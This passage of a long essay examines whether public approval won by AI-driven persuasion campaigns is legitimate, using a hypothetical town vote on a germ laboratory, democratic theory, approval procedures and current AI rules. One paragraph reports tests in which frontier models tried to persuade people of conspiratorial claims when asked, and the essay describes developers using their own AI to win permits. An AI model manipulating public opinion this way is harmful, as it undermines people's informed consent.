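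John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, argues that even a state worth having has no right to a citizen's obedience unless that citizen has actually agreed. If the same applies to towns, a vote would not bind the 4,800 even without AI canvassers. Immanuel Kant asked only whether everyone *could* have consented to a law, so his test applies to the terms of the deal, such as the laboratory's safety rules, rather than to the campaign. Neither view helps much in telling a fair campaign from an unfair one.

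Other philosophers base legitimacy on a fair procedure. They argue that people will always disagree about what is best, so the losers should accept a result reached by a method that treated everyone as equals. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. Defenders of voting reply that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, because it gives each of them a say. If equality means one vote each and an honest count, the town's decision is legitimate. But Philip Pettit thinks citizens need equal control over what their government does. A resident with one vote has much less control over the outcome than an institute that can argue with all 5,000 households.

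Theories of deliberative democracy also require citizens to exchange reasons before they vote. Jürgen Habermas argues that discussion gives a decision its authority, partly because people can expect discussion to produce reasonable results. The canvassers gave every household reasons and answered its objections, which few public meetings do. But residents who talked only to the canvassers never had to answer one another. Suppose the canvassers told parents about money for schools and retired soldiers about national defence. Followers of John Rawls would object, because they look for reasons that all reasonable citizens could share. Gerald Gaus and others would accept this as long as each reason is a good one, because they require only that people can converge on a decision, each for their own reasons.

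Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a properly conducted vote reveals the general will, meaning what is in the common interest, so the losers learn that they were mistaken about it. He added a condition that applies closely to the canvassers. If one faction grows so large that it prevails over all the others, he wrote, the vote expresses only that faction's opinion, and there is no longer a general will.

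A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet gives this idea a mathematical form. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each voter independently has a chance *q* of choosing it, and that there are *N* voters. When *N* is large, the chance that the majority is right is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(q-\tfrac{1}{2})\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98 percent. This is a strong argument for trusting large electorates, and it belongs to the fourth family of theories, which judge a decision by its results.

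A small amount of one-sided persuasion can make the argument fail. Suppose the laboratory is a bad idea and each voter has a 51 percent chance of seeing this. The canvassers then move three voters in every hundred from no to yes. Each voter now has a 48 percent chance of voting no, the expected result is 52 to 48 in favour, and the chance that the town makes the right decision falls from 98 percent to about 1 in 30,000. The same campaign would produce a yes if the laboratory were a good idea, so the town's approval is no longer evidence that it is one.

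An accurate canvasser could have the opposite effect, by raising each voter's chance of being right. On this view, what matters is whether the campaign informed people, and if an institute would have sent the same canvassers to promote a worse laboratory, there is little assurance that its campaign did. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), Peter combines the theories, arguing that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will because democratic decisions sometimes depart from what there is most reason to do.

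### The older quarrel over manufactured opinion

Long before AI, writers disagreed about whether organised persuasion corrupts public opinion or merely produces it. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann traced the democratic ideal to the isolated farming township, where people governed only affairs they knew first-hand. Modern voters, he argued, must judge a distant world through a few pictures in their heads, and whoever supplies the pictures influences the judgement. He warned that psychology and mass communication were refining the "manufacture of consent", and he wanted independent experts to collect reliable facts for decision-makers.

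The town in the example may resemble one of Lippmann's townships, because residents know about their own roads and house prices. But very few know how often a laboratory's airlocks fail, so on the main question they would be relying on somebody else's account even if no canvasser had called.

Edward Bernays, a founder of the public-relations industry, drew on Lippmann's analysis but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In "The Engineering of Consent" (1947), he advised leaders to study the public, plan their themes and timing, and apply tested techniques to win support. He called this the "very essence of the democratic process", because it exercises the freedom to persuade. Bernays admitted that demagogues could use the same methods, but he relied mainly on leaders to use them responsibly. His defence is weakest when only one side has access to these techniques.

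The economist Joseph Schumpeter was more pessimistic about voters. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that the popular will in politics is largely a "manufactured will", produced by the political process rather than driving it. He therefore redefined democracy as a competition between leaders for people's votes, which does not require the people to have a will beforehand. By this definition, the town's yes is not flawed merely because a campaign produced it, provided that rivals were free to compete.

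Schumpeter also noticed a difference between politics and commerce. Advertising cannot sell a bad cigarette forever, he wrote, because smokers try it and find out it is bad. Voters often cannot easily try out a decision before they are committed to it. For example, a laboratory that handles deadly germs may run safely for twenty years before anyone learns that the safety case was wrong.

Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) from Lippmann, but located the problem in ordinary news. They argued that five filters shape American reporting without anyone having to organise a campaign: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official sources, organised complaints, and anticommunism. Part of their evidence was that the New York Times gave more space to one priest killed by the Polish secret police in 1984 than to 100 religious victims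 in Latin American countries within the American sphere of influence. Critics answered that coverage can differ for reasons other than power, such as novelty. But if Herman and Chomsky were even partly right, people in a town without AI canvassers would not have had free opinions either. Their argument is also a reason to worry about who controls the sources, and the canvassers may have been the only source on the laboratory that reached everybody.

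These writers disagree partly about whether the public has a genuine will that a campaign could displace. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Christiano avoids that question by looking at how power is distributed. He starts from the fact that most citizens have little time, money or energy to spend on politics. They need what he calls informational power, the ability to find and understand information that bears on their interests and to spread information to others. Someone who can vote but can't find and understand such information, he writes, is like the owner of a car who can't drive.

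In his main model, employers learn about law and politics at work because their businesses depend on them, and they learn more by talking to one another. Employees who only follow orders get little of this free information, so they have less to check a message against, though they are no less intelligent. If wealthy groups also pay for most political messages, people with an advantage in both kinds of informational power are trying to influence people who lack both.

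Christiano counts this as manipulation when the persuader knowingly exploits a flaw in people's reasoning and they would otherwise have acted against the persuader's purpose. It can manipulate a public even if it works on only a small fraction of the people it reaches. He argues that political persuasion is legitimate when the persuader acknowledges that the two sides' interests may overlap and may also conflict. Canvassers would meet that standard if they said that the institute would gain from a yes, but not if they posed as neutral guides.

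Christiano describes his argument as extremely speculative, and the experiments on AI persuasion support it only partly. Knowledge and education made people only modestly harder to persuade, so the gap between his two groups may be smaller than in the model. He also points out that campaigners have always kept notes on the people they visit, and that an algorithm could be set to show people opposing views. He thinks algorithms differ in the amount of data they use, their precision and their speed.

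A public can also have a complaint when no individual does. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when applied to the structure of society than to one person's dealings with one system. Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022), in *Social media, emergent manipulation, and political legitimacy*, similarly deny that the wrong in targeted political campaigns is simply the sum of their effects on individuals. Every conversation in the town might therefore meet the standards for valid individual consent while the vote still lacks legitimacy.

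### Four tests of the town's vote

Whether the public consented depends on what the institute did. Suppose its canvassers said that they were AI and that the institute had sent them, but not that the system had tried different arguments on the first households and then chosen, for each later one, the argument most likely to work. Suppose also that a residents' group opposed the laboratory and managed to speak to 600 households, and that the laboratory's permit has no end date.

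**One test of consent is whether voters would still agree if they learned how the campaign had persuaded them.** John Christman proposed this test for one person's decisions, but it can be extended to a whole town. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people about a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect on their opinions. If votes responded in the same way, whether the town would still agree would depend on how many votes the campaign had won.

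| Added to the yes vote by the campaign | Yes vote without the campaign | Yes vote if half the effect survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51.5% |
| 3 points | 49% | 50.5% |
| 6 points | 46% | 49% |
| 21 points | 31% | 41.5% |

The last row uses the effect of the single open conversation in Kalla's trial. The majority remains after disclosure only if the campaign added less than four points. Halving the campaign's effect probably overstates the loss of support in this town, because the canvassers had already admitted whom they worked for, and people in the experiment received the disclosure before the conversation instead of after the decision.

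The test also has limits. It gives an answer for each voter, but a secret ballot hides who voted yes. If everyone were asked again some months later, their answers would reflect both what they had learned about the method and how much of the argument they had forgotten. Some might vote no to punish the institute, even though they still thought its reasons were good. Only 200 of the 5,200 yes voters, about 1 in 26, would have to switch sides to produce a tie.

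**Could the institute have made its methods public?** Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only by staying secret. The institute could have published its choice of arguments and the text of its conversations, with the residents' names removed. Opponents could then have corrected false claims and noticed any conflicting promises, such as a new road for one street and less traffic for the next. If the institute kept quiet because it expected to lose votes by publishing, the campaign fails the test. If it was only protecting its software from competitors, it is less clear that the campaign fails.

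However, an openly one-sided campaign passes this test too easily. Kalla's open persuader did far better than the hidden one, so an institute could publish everything and still win by reaching everybody first. Some innocent practices also fail the test. For example, human canvassers do not publish their notes on each voter, and few people think this invalidates an election.

**Did opponents have comparable means?** The town's vote fails this test most clearly, because the institute reached 5,000 households and its opponents reached 600. At early-2025 prices, recruiting and talking to all 5,000 would have cost the opponents about $13,200, only about $250 of it for the AI. A residents' group might raise that, but it would have a harder time persuading tired households to listen a second time, and a harder time still matching what the institute knows about its own design and safety record.

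People can reasonably disagree about what counts as comparable. Equal budgets for each side would give fifty objectors as much reach as thousands of supporters, while equal budgets per supporter would favour whichever side was already more popular. Even perfectly matched campaigns would leave out residents who wanted something else, such as a laboratory that does not handle the most dangerous germs, unless that option was on the ballot.

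**Can the town reverse the decision?** A later council might close the laboratory, remove the germs and convert the building. But by then hundreds of residents may work there and the town may depend on its taxes, which would make closure harder to vote for. An escape could be impossible to undo. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. Officials contained that outbreak, but a more contagious germ might have spread around the world. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months, so a temporary majority could grant a permanent permit and create a risk that lasts for decades.

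A reversible decision can still be unfair, and some legitimate decisions, such as building a dam, cannot be reversed. Refusing can also do permanent harm. If the laboratory would have developed a vaccine in time for the next epidemic, changing the town's mind afterwards would not bring back the people who died.

The vote fails on means, probably fails on reversibility, and may fail on the other two. These failures don't void the vote as fraud would, but they weaken the losers' obligation to accept the result and give the 4,800 a reasonable claim to a second vote under better conditions.

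### Persuasion as ordinary politics

The best defence of the town's decision is that democracies have always reached agreement through persuasion. Candidates knock on doors, campaigns hire people who know how to win arguments, and nobody expects voters to form their opinions alone. If a campaign's help disqualified a majority, nearly every majority would be disqualified. The canvassers may even have done some good by taking the time to answer questions from people whom politicians usually ignore.

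There is also no reason to treat the opinions people held before the campaign as pure. Fear of laboratories can come from films, rumours or opponents' leaflets. When the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered recombinant DNA research in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. If propaganda undermines a public's approval, it also undermines a refusal, so applying the four tests only to approvals would favour whatever already exists.

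This defence is weaker than it seems. Even if the status quo rests on propaganda, people usually picked up that propaganda from many sources over many years, and partly in the open, where others could contradict it. A neighbour who repeats a false rumour at a meeting might be corrected there, whereas the canvasser can make a false claim to one household without anyone who knows better hearing it.

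Campaigns used to depend on volunteers who believed in the cause enough to give up their evenings and who could refuse to repeat a claim that embarrassed them. A single AI system needs no volunteers and makes the same choice about a claim in all 5,000 conversations. It also learns what the whole town fears and wants, while each resident knows only her own conversation. If the system is wrong about airlocks, every household hears the same mistake, and the voters' errors no longer cancel out as Condorcet's theorem requires.

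Two rival systems would restore some of the contest, but much of it would still take place in private. The stronger objection to the town's campaign is therefore that it replaced a public argument with thousands of separate ones, all controlled by one interested party. This objection applies even if AI is no better than a human canvasser. An institute with 5,000 obedient employees would raise the same problem, but few institutes could afford them.

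### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The same question arises on a much larger scale in AI policy. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), supported by unions, religious groups and AI-safety organisations, repeats both conditions.

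Neither document defines buy-in. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) collects the dispute that followed. Dean Ball argued that any workable version of the Statement would need a global authority that would itself be dangerous. Scott Alexander replied that a declaration of values can come before a detailed plan, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the Statement to early calls to ban child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a short public statement, but a condition for lifting a ban eventually needs a definition, because somebody has to decide when it has been met.

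The most detailed plan for a ban on superintelligence does not list public approval among its conditions for lifting the restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power developers may use to train AI. The suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of success in making AI do what people intend, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. An executive council, initially made up of the two countries, would govern the agreement.

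The second condition matters because developers have a motive to meet it by campaigning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, recalled hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (AI about as capable as humans) or the public would not let them build it. A company close to superintelligence would presumably also have unusually persuasive AI. Developers' opponents also campaign. The Future of Life Institute started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Any standard for buy-in should apply equally to public opposition.

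Opinion polls are the simplest measure of consent. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which counts anyone undecided as an opponent. A developer could read a future poll just as generously in its own favor. A single poll also covers only one country at one moment, possibly just after a campaign.

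What public buy-in adds depends on why one thinks approval matters. If legitimacy comes from good results, buy-in adds little once scientists agree that the technology is safe, except perhaps as a check for anything they overlooked. If legitimacy comes from fair procedure, a referendum or a vote in an elected legislature might be enough. Deliberative democrats would want more. For example, the political theorist Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) proposes three stages: a quick worldwide consultation through existing chatbots; online discussions between people, facilitated by AI; and then citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, feeding into a global assembly.

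The first stage of Landemore's proposal could easily turn from measuring public opinion into campaigning to change it, because the only companies that can already reach hundreds of millions of people through AI are the ones that would need permission. Landemore accepts that such a consultation would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. She still wants to start there because time may be short, and notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and were corrected by later generations. That comparison is reassuring only if people could still correct the first decision, which those who most fear superintelligence doubt.

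The four tests give the phrase a usable meaning. Support would have to last for months after people had learned who was campaigning and how, which a single wave of conversations would be unlikely to achieve. Developers would have to publish what their systems told people about superintelligence, including in answers to ordinary questions. Opponents would need enough money and access to reach the same audience, and somebody other than the developers would have to run the consultation. Because a mistake might be permanent, "strong" should mean well over 52 percent, with a margin too large for a small change in a campaign's budget to reverse.

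The condition also does not specify whose approval counts. People in the towns next to the laboratory would share the risk of an escape but had no vote. Superintelligence would likewise put people in every country at risk, so the approval of a large majority of Americans would not be enough. Asking everyone is impractical in the short term and may be impossible in countries where people cannot campaign freely. The Statement also gives no rule for what happens if some publics agree and others refuse.

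The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine suggests that a technology can meet both conditions, though one reader of Mowshowitz's article doubted that any ever had, from fire to mobile phones, and suspected that the conditions were an excuse for a permanent ban. Parents volunteered more than a million American schoolchildren for the trial after years of publicity by the charity that paid for it. The publicity helped to produce that support and did not discredit it. But parents knew the disease at first hand, could refuse for their own child, and did not have to trust the vaccine's makers, because an independent team evaluated the results. Superintelligence would come with none of those protections by default. A public could insist on independent evaluation, but no individual could opt out.

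## Which approval procedures are hardest to rush

In the town example, the institute needed people its canvassers could reach at home to say yes once, on a single day. A regulator or legislature would have been a different kind of target. How hard a procedure is to rush depends on whether a campaign can shorten it, whether someone can fake the participants, how many separate people must agree, and whether they can later withdraw their approval.

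### Eight procedures compared

| Procedure | Can a campaign shorten it? | Can someone fake the participants? | Who must agree? | Can they withdraw the yes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Yes, by filling places sooner | Rarely in a clinic, more easily online | Each volunteer, sometimes thousands | Yes, at any time |
| Ethics committee | Slightly, by choosing a faster committee | No | Most of a small group | Yes, by suspending the study |
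| Regulator with discretion | Yes, by changing what counts as proof | No | Sometimes one senior official | Yes, but slowly |
| Public comment | No, but comments can sway or delay the decision | Yes, easily | Nobody, because comments bind no one | Does not apply |
| Legislature | Yes, through emergency procedures | Not the members, but the constituents who write to them | A majority, often in two chambers | Yes, with a new majority |
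| Referendum | Only by getting an earlier date | Rarely, because officials check the electoral roll | A majority of those voting | Usually only by another vote |
| Citizens' assembly | Hardly | Only if a recruiter cheats | Most of about 100 people, usually as advice | No, it disbands after reporting |
| Fixed waiting period | Only by changing the rule | Does not apply | Nobody | Gives others time to withdraw theirs |

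Public comment is the easiest procedure to fake, as the false letters among CiviClick's emails showed. Nobody can impersonate the head of a drug agency in the same way, but convincing one official may be enough to win approval, as with eteplirsen. An approval can then take years to undo. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

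An ethics committee has more members, but applicants can sometimes choose which committee to ask. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, revealed that it had sent three committees a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. Suppose five committees each have an independent 50 percent chance of approving a bad study. If a company needs only one approval and can try all five, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. Making applicants disclose earlier refusals would remove much of this advantage.

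A referendum is hard to fake and needs many people to agree, but a no is often less final than a yes, because backers who lose can try again and have no reason to ask for another vote once they win. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and accepted it in October 2009, after the government had obtained guarantees on tax and neutrality that made the offer somewhat better.

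A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence over several weekends and then make recommendations. Campaigners can't cultivate the members in advance because nobody knows who they will be. But after the draw, a lobbyist could study the 100 or so members one by one, so organisers have a reason to keep the names private until the assembly reports. The draw can also go wrong, as in 2018, when Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven replacement members after discovering that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Since the organisers choose the expert witnesses, a campaign may do better to lobby the organisers than the members.

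A fixed waiting period is the hardest procedure to shorten. A proposal's backers would have to get the rule changed or waived, which is usually more visible than winning over an official. But a waiting period only helps if somebody uses the time to check something or think again. Sweden uses the time well when it amends its constitution. Parliament must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between, so a campaign has to persuade both the old parliament and the newly elected one.

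### Why several veto points help, and when they don't

Suppose a project needs approval from *n* independent bodies, and each has a chance *p* of saying yes. The chance that they all do is

$$p^n$$

| Approvals needed | Chance of success at 50% each | At 60% each | At 87% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 87% |
| 3 | 13% | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 50% |

A campaign that raises the chance of approval at each body from 50 to 60 percent improves a project's overall chance by ten percentage points if one body must approve it, but by only about five if five must. With five bodies, the project still fails 92 times in 100. The campaign would have to raise the chance at each body to 87 percent to have an even chance of getting past all five. Under the contest model, this takes nearly seven times the opponents' effective effort at every body.

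Requiring approval from five bodies protects most when they decide independently. If they all follow the same public mood, the protection is closer to that of a single body. Suppose the mood is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each body approves 90 percent of the time when it is good and 10 percent when it is bad. Each body still has a 50 percent chance of approving overall, but the chance that all five approve is about 30 percent, compared with about 3 percent if they decided independently. A single publicity campaign that makes a good mood more likely would raise the chance of approval at all five. Officials who all consult the same chatbot would have a similar problem.

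Veto points work better when the people who hold them judge different things. A safety engineer, a volunteer and a town council are unlikely to make the same mistake, and an argument that persuades one may not persuade the others.

Backers can also lobby to merge the approvals. If a single body with a 60 percent chance of saying yes replaces the five, the chance of success rises from 8 to 60 percent, even though no one's standards have changed. Merging can be justified, because separate bodies often ask for the same documents. Britain's Planning Act 2008 replaced several consents for major infrastructure with one. Sharing the paperwork while leaving each body free to refuse would save much of the time and keep the protection.

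### Checking who is speaking

An identity check stops people from sending letters in somebody else's name. According to Planning Magazine, the Southern California air agency has considered requiring human verification for every comment. Milder options include asking for a ZIP code, or verifying people before letting them comment anonymously. None of these would screen out comments from real residents whom a campaign has paid or misled. Stricter checks also put off people who fear a data leak, who may be the ones with the most to lose from speaking.

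California chose a different approach in SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no vote against it at any stage. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, the bill's sponsor, Senator Cabaldon, told listeners to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting.

Under California's SB 1159, AI systems do not count as persons or members of the public in the state's laws on open meetings, public records, rule-making and environmental review (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. Residents may still use AI to write their own comments if they do so at roughly the volume and frequency of ordinary participation, so the summary in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI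 framework just got stronger* (2026), that comments at local meetings must come from real people, is a little too simple.

The law probably does less than its supporters hope, for several reasons:

- No agency was treating AI as a person beforehand. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, therefore found it unclear what the change would do.
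- The law lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The committee described these as tools for audio, images and video, whereas most public comments are text. They would be more useful against a fake speaker on a video call.
- The ban on impersonation covers only AI, so it probably would not reach a simple program like the college student's in the net neutrality case. The section that contains the ban also sets no penalty.

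Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an official could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and ignore them, and that checking properly would mean questioning people who have a right to comment under an alias. The later exception for people's own use of AI addresses only part of this, since somebody still has to judge what volume is ordinary.

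Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that disclosure helps most when it names the client and the goal, not just the use of AI. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements, including those meant to influence legislation, to disclose who paid for them and how much. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, so small campaigns as well as large ones lost a cheap channel. California's older, narrower law on bots forbids using a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to sell something or influence an election, so it does not cover a campaign aimed at a planning board.

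Lobbying registers help reporters and opponents find out who is paying for a meeting, but they miss most of what AI makes cheaper. The main US federal lobbying law does not cover campaigns that urge the public to write to officials, and people who spend less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying generally don't count as lobbyists. If software does the research and drafting, fewer people may reach that threshold. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who contact ministers and the most senior civil servants, but not a company's own staff. Broader registers would catch more, but the paperwork would burden a small charity much more than an energy company.

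### Giving people time and another view

A cooling-off period lets people reverse a decision after the persuader has left. For example, American buyers have three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. In the *Levers* experiments, more than half of a conversation's effect on opinions wore off within a month, so much of a persuader's influence might fade during a month-long cooling-off period, but probably much less would fade in three days.

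The pause works only if the persuader stays away. If the institute's canvassers can call every week, a longer wait before the vote gives them more time to campaign and favours whichever side can afford to keep going. Waiting also burdens people who have already made up their minds, and for a patient with a fast-growing cancer a month may be too long. Some people who had agreed all along would forget to confirm, and the pause would not have protected them from anything. A sensible rule would keep long waits for decisions that people cannot undo, such as Nadia's agreement to be infected.

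If approvals expire unless renewed, a brief majority cannot grant a permanent permit. The EU's conditional approvals for medicines last one year at a time, while the company collects further evidence. Renewal can become routine, however, especially once a town depends on the project. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry also makes projects riskier for investors. If a laboratory's permit needs renewing every five years and each renewal has a 90 percent chance, the laboratory has only a 73 percent chance of operating for 20 years, and that risk would leave some good projects without funding.

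AI could also argue the other side, as the second AI did in Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories. This is attractive for trial recruitment because the volunteer is already paying attention and the conversation costs very little. A clinic could give Nadia an hour with a system designed only to explain why people refuse.

This safeguard depends on who builds the opposing AI. A sponsor could supply a weak one, so an ethics committee or a patients' group should choose it. If both systems run on the same underlying model, they may share the same errors and omissions. Another hour of argument also burdens volunteers, and might frighten some of them out of a trial that would suit them.

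### What the rules on AI allow

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal ban on AI manipulation. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

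A recruiter that invented a safety record for Nadia's trial might well break this rule. One that gave her only true, favourable facts would be much harder to prosecute. So would the institute's canvassers, because someone would have to prove that winning the vote was likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. The Act separately classes AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight rather than a ban.

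AI developers' own policies restrict some campaigns that the law does not. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic narrowed a similarly broad ban in September 2025 to focus on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting, which leaves room for ordinary policy advocacy. The narrower rule is easier to defend, since a ban on all lobbying would also cover a residents' group drafting a letter to its council.

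Both kinds of policy depend on the developer noticing the breach, and a campaign can instead download a model and run it privately. The models do not reliably refuse either. In tests from August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade people of controversial and conspiratorial claims almost every time researchers asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that newer GPT and Claude models have become better at refusing and that Gemini has become worse.

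Developers also disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious dangers of AI. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for catching severe risks before release, in December 2023, with persuasion as one of four tracked categories. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

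Persuasion fits the last of those criteria badly because it usually works slowly and people can change their minds back. That is a fair reason to treat it differently from a biological weapon, though a permit won through persuasion may stay in force after opinion shifts back.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably cause severe harm by doing so. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports that version 3.1, published in April, was still the latest in late September.

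Google recommends protecting models that reach its manipulation threshold against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends stronger security for models that could automate AI research, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. Approval procedures are among those defences, so the policy partly relies on their being sound.

Google can still release a model that reaches the threshold, but it must first judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgement with a written safety case. It may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and less protected. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

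Google DeepMind (2026) describes testing for manipulation in experiments much like those on political persuasion. The experiments compare people who use no AI with people who use a model that the researchers steer more or less explicitly, and they measure both behaviour and attitudes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes such an assessment and testing by outsiders. Its checks on safeguards against misuse cover cyberattacks and weapons but have no section on manipulation.

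These policies have a larger gap when it comes to approval. Google's threshold deals with misuse by others, and usage policies govern customers. Neither is designed to restrain a developer that uses its own AI to get a permit for its data centre or a weaker law on its models.

### The cost of making approval slower

Every safeguard that adds time also delays projects that should be approved. Suppose that nine out of ten new drugs would each save 1,000 lives a year, and that the tenth would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. Waiting an extra six months would lead to an average of 450 deaths per drug. If the wait exposed half of the harmful drugs, it would prevent an average of 250 deaths, so it would do more harm than good. A two-month wait that exposed just as many would lead to an average of 150 deaths, so it would be worthwhile.

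People who campaign for speed can also be right. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pressed the FDA to give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs, and their pressure helped bring about today's accelerated approvals. An approval procedure that nobody could hurry would have made those patients wait longer.

A procedure can be quick without being easy to manipulate, because much of the delay in approval protects nobody. An application that waits eight months in a queue gets no more scrutiny than one that waits a week. Five one-year reviews take five years in sequence but only one year if they run at the same time, and each body can still refuse. Agencies would need more staff for this, because reviewers would sometimes work on a project that another body is about to reject. Setting the standard of proof in advance also saves time and leaves less for a campaign to argue about.

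Two decisions about hydroxychloroquine in 2020 show the difference. In March, after President Trump had promoted the drug as a treatment for COVID-19, the FDA authorised its emergency use in hospitals on thin evidence. That same month, British researchers started RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. It enrolled its first patient nine days after the team drafted the plan, with approval from the regulator and an ethics committee. In early June, RECOVERY showed that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and the FDA revoked its authorisation ten days later. That month the trial also showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid with no comparable campaign behind it, saved lives.
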